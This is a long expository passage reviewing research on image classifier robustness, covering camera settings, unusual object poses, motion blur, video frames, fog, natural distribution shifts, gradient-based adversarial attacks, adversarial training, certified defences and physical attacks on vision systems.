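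Yuan and colleagues then photographed a model dog, a frog and two cars under three lighting conditions. Auto exposure averaged 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. The pilot's 12 combinations of object and light are too few to rank the two methods reliably, but Lens showed no sign of the large advantage it had on the released prints. Choosing the best photograph in hindsight gave 97.9%, but luck inflates this figure because each combination had 288 manual settings to choose from.

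These results weaken the claim that auto exposure is badly suited to classifiers in general. They apply directly only to the prints, because Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the screen experiment. They also did not test MVP, whose gains over auto exposure come from the same two datasets as Lens's gains. Camera settings still matter, because in every new set-up a randomly chosen manual setting scored more than 20 points below auto exposure.

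*ADEPT* (Kim, Yang and Kim, 2026) provides evidence from a different task that adaptive control can beat auto exposure outside these datasets. The researchers built a controller for a mobile robot that estimates distances from single images. The robot cannot rely on a long exposure in a dark room, because the image blurs when it turns. The researchers used measured distances to find the best of several exposures of nearly the same view, then trained a small network to predict how far the distance estimates from other exposures would differ from those of the best one. On the robot, the controller scores each new photograph and uses recent scores to choose the next shutter time and gain, so it need not photograph every view 27 times.

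Across nine combinations of scene and lighting, average depth error was 14.6% lower with the controller than with the camera's built-in auto exposure. This improvement is much smaller than the one from Lens on the released prints, and the controller had to be trained with measured distances, which Lens does not need. One of the researchers also worked on ImageNet-ES, ImageNet-ES-Diverse and MVP, so the result is not fully independent of that work.

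## Viewpoint, camera motion and weather in rendered scenes, video and natural images

A printed image in front of a fixed camera stays flat and still, but a camera on the road may record a bus from an odd angle, while passing it at speed, or through fog. Researchers study these conditions with rendered 3D scenes, video and collections of new photographs.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

People usually photograph objects upright and from familiar angles, so a training set contains few overturned buses. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested how much this matters. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, which were 20 vehicles and 10 street objects, such as a traffic light, all from ImageNet classes. They rendered each object on a plain background so the classifier could not use the surroundings as clues. Inception-v3, a standard network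 of the time, correctly classified 83.2% of renderings from common angles, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the renderings was not a serious obstacle.

They then rotated each object randomly in all three dimensions and placed it at random positions in front of the camera. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in only 3.1% of poses. From a correctly classified pose, the smallest forward or backward tilt that caused an error was typically about 8°.

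The median object's accuracy varied by at most 2.3 percentage points across bright, medium and dark lighting. Accuracy was only about 3%, so it had little room to fall, and this does not show that lighting is harmless for objects in ordinary poses. Lighting did change which mistakes the network made. Of the labels that were among the 50 it predicted most often for an object under at least one setting, typically only 47% were in the top 50 under all three.

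The 3.1% figure also overstates the effect of rotation, because many random positions put the object far from the camera, and the network was right mostly when the object was close. Alcorn and colleagues regard classification from an arbitrary pose as ill-posed. Some poses hide the features that identify an object, so part of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

Confidence helped somewhat to identify errors, since it was typically 41% for correct answers and 21% for wrong ones. However, errors made with at least 70% confidence occurred across the whole range of poses. Alcorn and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, and ResNet-50 typically misclassified 99.4% of them. In about 28% of these errors, ResNet-50 chose the same wrong label as Inception-v3, so comparing the two networks would not reveal them.

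More training data helped mainly with the objects it showed. After AlexNet trained on random poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. Much of the uncertainty was therefore epistemic, but reducing it for a whole class, such as buses, would require training on many different buses, not just many views of one.

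### Newer models and people

Networks have improved since 2018. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites a failure rate of 14.5% on random poses for EfficientNet-L2, a network pretrained on 300 million images. The objects and poses differ from those in Alcorn's test, so the two failure rates are not directly comparable.

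Ollikka and colleagues rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, and had people and models choose between two labels for each image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Who or what answered | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, image shown for 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, image shown for 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
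| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with enough time identified nearly every rotated object, so the images contained enough information to choose between the two labels. The networks' errors were therefore mostly epistemic. Gemini came close to human accuracy on this task, but why it did so much better than the others is unclear from this result.

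The choice of images put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues selected 45 of the 96 rotated images because EfficientNet had misclassified them, and used its mistaken answers as the wrong options. On the other 51 images, the five networks averaged 80.0% and people still scored nearly 100%, so selection explains only part of the gap between people and networks.

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of CLIP on rendered objects and ranked each object's views by the probability that the classifier gave to the right label. Accuracy on the worst views was 12.0%. The paper's method, FoCal, uses a generative model to produce views of the object from other angles, then classifies the view it scores as most typical. This raised accuracy on the worst views to 62.0%.

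The 12.0% is accuracy on the views that the classifier's own probabilities marked as worst, so it does not estimate accuracy on random views. This selection also inflates the improvement, because almost any other view would do better than one chosen for being bad. FoCal needs far more computation than a single prediction, and the generative model's images of the object's hidden sides are guesses.

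Newer models also differ in how well they handle changes in viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests correspondence between views instead of classification accuracy. DINOv3, DINOv2 and CLIP were among the strongest models, while SigLIP2 and TIPS degraded substantially at extreme viewpoints. DINOv3 was generally the best, but it was one of the worst on coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme angles.

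### Motion blur

If the image of an object moves across the sensor while the shutter is open, its light spreads over a line of pixels:

blur length = image speed × exposure time

When a camera moves sideways, an object directly in front of it crosses the image at a speed equal to the focal length in pixels times the camera's speed, divided by the distance to the object. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a camera moving at 10 metres per second past a sign 20 metres away gives an image speed of 600 pixels per second. An exposure of 1/60 of a second then blurs the sign by 10 pixels. A sign half as far away would blur twice as much.

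An exposure of 1/1000 of a second would reduce the blur to 0.6 pixels, but the sensor would collect only about a seventeenth of the light, so the signal-to-noise ratio would fall by a factor of about four.

### Neighbouring video frames

Classifiers also make mistakes in video when there is little visible blur. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos and up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds each way). Four trained annotators removed neighbours that differed noticeably in motion, background or blur. The basic test required the classifier to label the chosen frame correctly, and a stricter test required it to label every remaining frame in the set correctly as well.

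| ResNet-50 training | Video source | Chosen frame | Worst frame in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | ImageNet-Vid | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Further training on video | ImageNet-Vid | 80.8% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet only | YouTube-BB | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| Further training on video | YouTube-BB | 91.4% | 82.0% |

Further training on video raised accuracy in both tests, but on ImageNet-Vid the gap between them stayed at about 15 points. Adding Gaussian blur to the training images also barely changed the gap. Large visible changes are not the main cause, since omitting the human review widened the gap by less than two points for a larger network.

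The strict scoring makes the instability look worse than it is in a typical frame. A drop from 67.5% to 52.5% means about 22% of the sets whose central frame was classified correctly contained at least one error. If errors in the 20 neighbours were independent, an error rate of just over 1% per frame would produce this result. Errors probably cluster, so the true rate is likely higher. Shankar and colleagues note that *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), which used a less strict measure and no human review, found a loss of only about 3% for frames up to 0.3 seconds apart.

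The most relevant measure depends on how a system uses its predictions. If a car brakes whenever a single frame is classified as a stop sign, one misclassified frame can make it brake unnecessarily. A vote over 20 frames would remove most isolated errors, but not a mistake that persists throughout the clip.

### The Wellington posterior

A standard classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so repeating the prediction doesn't show how reliable it is. In *Scene Uncertainty and the Wellington Posterior of Deterministic Image Classifiers*, Tsuei, Golatkar and Soatto (2021) instead ask whether another image of the same scene would get the same label. They call the distribution of labels over all such images the Wellington posterior, after the Duke of Wellington's remark that strategy requires guessing what lies on the other side of the hill.

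With T images of one scene, the estimate is

P(label k | scene) ≈ (number of images that the classifier labels k) / T

The Wellington posterior measures the stability of a label, not its accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 17 of 20 images of a stop sign "stop" and three "speed limit". The estimated probabilities are 85% and 15%, and the entropy is 0.61 bits. If it labels all 20 "speed limit", the entropy is zero even though every answer is wrong.

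Tsuei and colleagues measured how often a classifier's label differed from its most common label for the same scene. The rate was 9.3% for Shankar's ImageNet-Vid frames and 3.2% for Objectron, a set of videos in which people move a smartphone around a stationary object. They also made two small test sets, one photographed and one rendered, with a wider range of camera positions and two objects from every Objectron class. The rate rose to 22.7% on the photographed set and 29.1% on the rendered set. A short video shows only some of the possible views, so it can make a classifier look more stable than it is. Some of the increase may also come from other differences between the small sets and the training videos.

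In practice, a classifier often has only one image of a scene, so Tsuei and colleagues tried to predict the variation between video frames from a single frame. They altered the image digitally, reconstructed the scene in 3D, or varied the network, for instance by using an ensemble of 20 networks. None of the methods matched the measured variation well, and their average error was about as large as the average uncertainty they were meant to predict. Digital alteration did worst. The researchers call their attempts unsuccessful, partly because 20 video frames are a poor sample of the possible images of a scene.

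### Fog

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds scattered light, called airlight, from the fog itself. For each pixel, the standard model is

observed = scene × t + airlight × (1 − t), where t = exp(−density × distance)

Here t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. At a density of 0.03 per metre and a distance of 50 metres, t is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. If the dark and light parts of a sign have brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.8 and the airlight is 0.9, the camera records about 0.74 and 0.88. The difference in brightness falls from 0.6 to 0.13, which is 22% of its original size.

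In fog, the light reaching the camera from an object falls exponentially with distance. In the same fog, the fraction that gets through, t, is about 0.74 at 10 metres and 0.05 at 100 metres. Software can stretch the remaining contrast, but this also amplifies the sensor's noise.

Ozdag, Raj and colleagues, in *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations*, tested an Inception network on street scenes with computer-generated fog. They took clear-weather photographs from Cityscapes, a driving dataset recorded with pairs of cameras, and estimated distance from the difference between the two views. They then applied a fog model with several densities and airlight levels. For each photograph, they kept the foggy version closest to the original that still changed the network's label.

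Ozdag and colleagues list 62 photographs whose label changed under generated fog from car, traffic light or bike to something else, such as "submarine" or "fountain". The paper gives no overall accuracy, so the failure rate is unknown. Not every changed label is clearly an error, because a street photograph can contain several classes. One label changed from "traffic light" to "minivan", and both objects could have been in the scene. The examples show that generated fog can cause serious mistakes, but not how often real fog does.

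Some other weather tests do not measure classification accuracy. Mask2Former was tested on segmentation (labelling every pixel) in real photographs of bad weather and night, and tests on the MUAD driving dataset cover tasks such as detection and segmentation. Singhal and colleagues used 2,000 day-and-night pairs of rendered street scenes. Their scoring function ranked the daytime version higher in 91% of pairs, but the test did not measure whether a classifier labelled the night scenes correctly.

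### Do gains on simulated shifts carry over?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The natural shifts used unmodified images, including Shankar's video frames and ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure.

As on ImageNet-C, a model can score well under a shift just by being more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

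ρ = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy predicted from the standard set

The prediction comes from a trend fitted to models with no special robustness training. If the trend predicts 65% for a model that actually scores 67%, the model's effective robustness is 2 points.

Effective robustness to simulated corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and explained about 6% of the variation. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average over all corruptions did, but training on them did not produce substantial gains on ImageNetV2.

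The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which gave small and inconsistent gains. The best of these models reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images showed no benefit. Training on fractions of ImageNet, from half down to one thirty-second, changed accuracy but not effective robustness. Variety may matter more than the number of images, but these experiments are not enough to tell.

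The result also depends on the natural shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, AugMix combined with DeepAugment gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. None of the main natural test sets isolates fog, rain or snow, so Taori and colleagues did not show that simulated weather is useless for predicting performance in real weather.

The later ImageNet-ES results partly agree, since gains on simulated corruptions did not reliably carry over to camera photographs. DINOv2-g and OpenCLIP-h, which were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, performed much better on these photographs than ResNet-50, but they are also much larger networks, so training data may not explain the whole difference. Large datasets also do not remove every weakness. Singhal and colleagues found that CLIP has trouble with unusual views, which they attribute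 partly to the scarcity of such views on the internet.

### Control and realism

The three designs make different compromises between control and realism:

| Design | What stays the same | What changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes | Object, background and, if desired, light | Pose, by a known amount | The objects or poses may be unrealistic |
| Neighbouring video frames | Object and scene | Small natural changes, often several at once | The cause of an error is hard to isolate |
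| New photographs | Class list | Objects, scenes, cameras and photographers | Many differences could explain a loss |

Extra checks can help rule out other explanations for a drop in accuracy. When Ollikka and colleagues rotated their rendered objects by only 10°, the five networks still scored between 91% and 100%, so the unusual poses caused the large losses, not the rendering. For ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues cite evidence that people classify the old and new photographs about equally well, so the new ones are unlikely to be simply harder to recognise.

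Any of these designs can give misleading results if the images were selected because a particular model got them wrong. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Rapid progress on such a test may therefore partly reflect how its images were chosen. The same is true of tests that use rotated objects selected because EfficientNet failed on them.

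## Adversarial perturbations: images altered to cause errors

An attacker can start from a photograph that a network classifies correctly and search for a small change that makes the network misclassify it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to look for images that the network already gets wrong, such as those in ImageNet-A.

### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

Researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker is trying to achieve and how much the image may change. A robustness score is hard to interpret unless the threat model used in the test is also reported.

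In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's design and all its parameters, and can therefore calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can usually only submit images and see the network's answers. *fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter black-box setting, in which the attacker sees no answers and knows only the image size. Most robustness tests are white-box, on the reasoning that a network that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand one who knows less.

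An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label. A targeted attack must cause a specific wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, which is harder.

Digital images store three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. The most common limit on a perturbation allows every value to change, but none by more than a small amount ε. An ε of 8/255 means eight steps on this scale. Another common limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Some tests instead limit how many pixels can change, but not by how much.

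Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried within the stated limit. Images that the network misclassifies without any attack count as failures too. Since a stronger attack may exist, the measured value is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy.

### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from 2014, does this in one step:

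x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each brightness value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate, raising a value by ε if that increases the loss and lowering it by ε if not.

The gradient is accurate only for images very close to x, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

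δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(x + δₜ₋₁, y)))

The change after t steps is δₜ, the step size is α, and "proj" cuts any value past the limit back to it. The search usually starts from a small random change. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255 when training networks to resist attack. Without the random start, a brightness value of 100 whose gradient stays positive would go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stay there.

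An attack that raises the loss keeps lowering the probability of the correct label even after the prediction has changed, so the network can end up very confident in a wrong answer.

### Why a chosen change does more than noise

A simple linear score shows how a barely visible change can have a large effect. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of them, and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. The attacker raises each value with a positive weight by 4/255 and lowers each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then adds to the score:

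150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36

If the score is the "yield" logit minus the "stop" logit, this shift of 2.36 would put "yield" above "stop" in the earlier three-class softmax example, where "stop" led by 2.

Now suppose that each value instead goes up or down by 4/255 at random. Most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006

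The chosen change is about 388 times as effective as random changes. Random changes would have to be about six times the whole brightness range to shift the score by 2.36, which is impossible because pixel values can't go outside that range.

Deep networks are not linear, but over small changes they are often close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. The attacker's advantage over noise is a factor of √n for n values, so it grows with image size. Accuracy on the noisy images in ImageNet-C is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under attack. Some researchers study random changes for their own sake. *PRBench* (2025), for example, is a benchmark of probabilistic robustness, which concerns how likely a random change is to cause an error rather than whether any change can.

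RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks designed to resist attack, also lists a normally trained WideResNet, a common design for small images. This network classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly without an attack, and 0.00% under attack with a limit of 8/255.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the main defence. It searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss after the worst allowed change:

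minimise over θ: average of [maximum over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y)]

In practice, the software attacks each batch of training images using the network's current parameters, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. It has to compute new attacks after every update because the network has changed. On RobustBench, an early network from 2018, trained this way with PGD, has 87.14% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 44.04% under attack.

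The repeated attacks add a lot of computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each training update require nine times as much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced the computation by training mostly on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. For one vision transformer, using images of 112 × 112 pixels before the final period cut computation by 75% compared with using full-size images throughout. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.5 points and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack by 2.0 points.

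Training with only one-step attacks can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained with FGSM at a limit of 12/255 on CIFAR-10 kept 80.23% accuracy on clean images but had 0.00% under a stronger attack. Such a network has learned to resist the one-step attack without becoming robust to small changes in general. Two modified one-step methods avoided this collapse at the same limit, with 30% and 32% robust accuracy, but their clean accuracy was lower, at 63% and 71%.

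Successful adversarial training also costs clean accuracy. A likely reason is that some fine patterns help a network classify ordinary photographs but are easy for an attacker to reverse, so a robust network has to do without them. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the cost for the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The table covers the cases where the clean accuracy of a normally trained network with exactly the same design is known:

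| Dataset | Limit | Networks compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 30 | 8.5 points |

The comparison is imperfect because Bunzel took the normal networks' accuracies from published papers and model collections, where training recipes differ. But *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained three sizes of one design both normally and adversarially, and found that adversarial training caused a similar loss, about 10% of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

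Researchers disagree on whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical argument that it is inherent, as well as later claims to have reconciled accuracy with robustness. The average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, so at least part of the early loss came from weaker designs and training.

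### Weak attacks and the move to standard tests

For years, many defences seemed strong because researchers tested them with attacks that missed harmful changes to the images. PGD needs a useful gradient to find these changes. If a defence makes the loss flat or jagged around an image, or makes the logits so extreme that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, PGD has no useful direction to follow and fails, even though a harmful change exists within the limit. Defences that add randomness can disrupt the attack in a similar way, because the gradient differs each time the software calculates it.

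AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, combines four attacks and needs no tuning for the network under test. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label. The fourth tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the network's outputs, so it can still work when the gradient is missing. An image counts toward the network's robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

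The *RobustBench* abstract reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all of the original published evaluations, which means it found failures they had missed. On the 2020 RobustBench leaderboard, four defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% on CIFAR-10 had robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.

Even against networks with real robustness, the choice of attack makes a difference. The last two rows of this table come from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, who tested on 1,000 ImageNet images:

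| Network | Limit | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet with modified one-step training, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.8% | 51.3% (50 steps) | 42.4% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 4/255 | 71.0% | 46.5% (100 steps) | 42.2% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7% | 63.9% (100 steps) | 62.3% |

Testing with projected gradient descent (PGD) alone overstates robust accuracy by 9 percentage points for the first network and by less than 2 for the last. A difference this large could change the ranking of two defences.

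RobustBench excludes networks that use randomness or solve an optimisation problem while making a prediction, since these features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence, and AutoAttack raises a warning when its result looks too favourable to the defence.

Standard tests can still overestimate robustness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared two attacks that may change only a few pixels, a new one and the established sAA, in 18 main settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The new attack was significantly stronger in eight settings and level with sAA in nine. In those eight, sAA had overestimated the networks' robustness.

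### The best scores so far

Bunzel gives the leading networks on RobustBench as of July 2026. The last row is from Wang and colleagues, who tested their own network with AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images, following RobustBench's procedure:

| Dataset | Limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% |
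| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ViT-g/14 trained on web images | 83.9% | 71.0% |

MeanSparse modifies a trained network's internal features. The values of 75.28% for CIFAR-10 and 71.0% for ImageNet appear to be the highest reported at these limits. However, the newest entry on RobustBench dates from 2024, so more recent networks may have done better.

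Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The best robust accuracy rose from about 44% for the 2018 network to 65.87% in October 2020, then by nine points over the next four years. The leading network still misclassifies a quarter of these small images when their pixels change by at most eight brightness steps, while normally trained networks reach 99.5% accuracy on unaltered images.

The ImageNet result came from training at a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues' network has about one billion parameters and was trained on about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The best earlier network in their comparison, which had a fifth as many parameters and was trained only on ImageNet, scored 59.6%. Increasing the data alone, by replacing ImageNet with a dataset ten times as large without adding training steps, raised accuracy under PGD by only 1.1 points.

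Robustness to changes under one limit carries over only partly to other limits. Wang and colleagues trained the network only against attacks that limit the change to each value. It scored 70.4% against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2, but 46.7% against changes totaling up to 75 across all values. The limit on the total lets an attacker make large changes in a few places.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

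Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much scale alone could improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that robust accuracy with perturbations of up to 8/255 will level off near 90%, however large the network and dataset become. Matching human performance would require about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024.

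They then looked at why the curve flattens. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and misclassified 2,629 attacked images. Three members of the research team classified these images and averaged about 64% accuracy, far lower than on the original versions. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau.

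The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had destroyed or replaced the object. For about 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for example when a horse had come to look like another animal. The rest showed nothing recognisable. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

These 727 images violate the usual assumption that an attack leaves the correct label unchanged, which would make the uncertainty mostly epistemic. If people cannot tell what an image shows, the attack has created aleatoric uncertainty. If they agree on a new class, the test counts a reasonable answer as wrong. The exact number is uncertain because only three raters, all from the project's own team, judged the images. The effect probably also depends on the network, since changes that people hardly notice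 can fool a normally trained network, whereas fooling a robust one requires altering features that people also rely on.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks classify images much as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two robust ImageNet networks to choose different classes, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the same two classes.

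Each of the four networks agreed with the participants on about half of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The average over all four had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two networks must match any given answer, but the similar rates show that no single network was clearly closest to people. The participants mostly agreed with each other, since the majority answer of the others predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

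A further 17 robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of choices, while participants agreed with each other on 81.3%. Even after adversarial training, therefore, networks and people differ substantially in how they divide images into classes.

### More training data without adversarial training

Most networks in use have had no adversarial training, but large training datasets might still give some protection. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The six test categories were random changes, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture, pasted-in objects, and the existing ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R test sets. Because they did not use gradient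 attacks, their results have more in common with tests of corruptions than with AutoAttack.

They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that become misclassified. Its average over the six categories followed this trend:

success rate (%) ≈ 55.5 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

This gives about 36% for a training set of 1.2 million images and 23% for one of 22 billion. A dataset 18,000 times as large prevents only about a third of the failures. This may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points.

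Data quality also seemed to matter. Attacks had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, against DINOv2-g, whose developers had curated its training images. The model had also done well on the camera photographs of ImageNet-ES.

The study included several multimodal models, which learn from images and text together. SigLIP models came close to DINOv2-g but had trained on about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models did worse than the trend predicts for their amount of data, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspect this is because the captions and images collected from the web were of poor quality. For PaliGemma, a model that can answer questions about pictures, they trained a simple classifier on its internal image features. This tests how robust the features are to the changes, but not how the full model would answer a question about an altered image. These results don't show how multimodal models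 perform against an attacker who can calculate gradients.

Six people classified images behind one of the geometric masks and scored above 93% at every level of opacity, so the masks left enough information to identify the object. Most of the five models tested on the same task became much less accurate, often even at the lowest opacity. Further training on masked images helped a ResNet-50 classify images behind masks of other shapes, but not behind masks in new colours.

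### A guarantee from random noise

RobustBench cites Cohen and colleagues (2019) as an example of a defence with a provable guarantee, which testing with attacks cannot give. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each brightness value. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, where p is above 50%. Then no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

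R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the returned label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, it is about 1.28, and R is about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst arrangement of classes around the image. Suppose a flat boundary separates the images that get the top label from all the others. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the top label's side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the image towards the boundary by less than 0.64 still leaves most of the noisy copies on that side. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary is worse for the defender, so the guarantee covers every attack within the radius.

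A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the limits in standard tests. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each value to change by about 3/255. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per value would require a radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the top label would need a probability above 99.9%. For a 224 × 224 image, a radius of 0.64 spread evenly allows each value to change by less than half a brightness step.

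The probability p also has to be estimated from a sample, and a sample of 1,000 noisy copies takes 1,000 runs of the network for each prediction. If 900 of the copies get the same label, a cautious lower bound on p is about 87%, and the certified radius falls to 0.56. Even if all 1,000 get the same label, the bound is only about 99.3% and the radius 1.23.

Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p. With σ = 0.5, the noise's standard deviation is half the full brightness range, so engineers have to train the network on very grainy images. Like the Wellington posterior, the certificate concerns only whether the label is stable, not whether it is correct.

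### Attacks in the physical scene

All the attacks described so far edit the image file. An attacker who can only alter the physical scene has a harder task, because the change must work from different distances and angles and in different light. A pattern of tiny pixel changes depends on each change lining up with the right weight in the model, and a slight shift, blur or change of scale spoils that alignment. Sensor noise alone does less harm, because its random changes mostly cancel out.

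Physical attacks therefore tend to use larger, visible changes. Marchisio and colleagues list several from earlier research. Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on road signs to mislead a sign classifier, Sharif and colleagues added glasses to faces to mislead face recognition, and Man and colleagues used a projector to insert patterns into a camera's image. A shadow cast on a sign could in principle do the same without leaving a trace.

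A sticker has less effect from farther away because it takes up fewer pixels in the image. With the 1,200-pixel focal length used earlier for motion blur, a sticker 10 centimetres wide is 24 pixels wide in the image at 5 metres and only 6 at 20 metres. An attack that works in nearby photographs may therefore fail for most of a car's approach.

Marchisio and colleagues' own attack imitates rain, snow or hail on the camera lens. They overlaid a fixed pattern of coloured pixels on 200 CIFAR-10 images and tested three networks. The clean error rates are for the whole test set:

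| Network | Clean images | Fake rain | Fake snow | Fake hail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 25.1% | 72% | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-32 | 7.7% | 67% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| CapsNet | 20.2% | 36% | 30% | 63% |

The values, which the paper calls success rates, are the share of images misclassified, including those the network would have got wrong anyway. Fake snow therefore raised CapsNet's error rate by only about 10 percentage points, compared with about 72 for ResNet-32.

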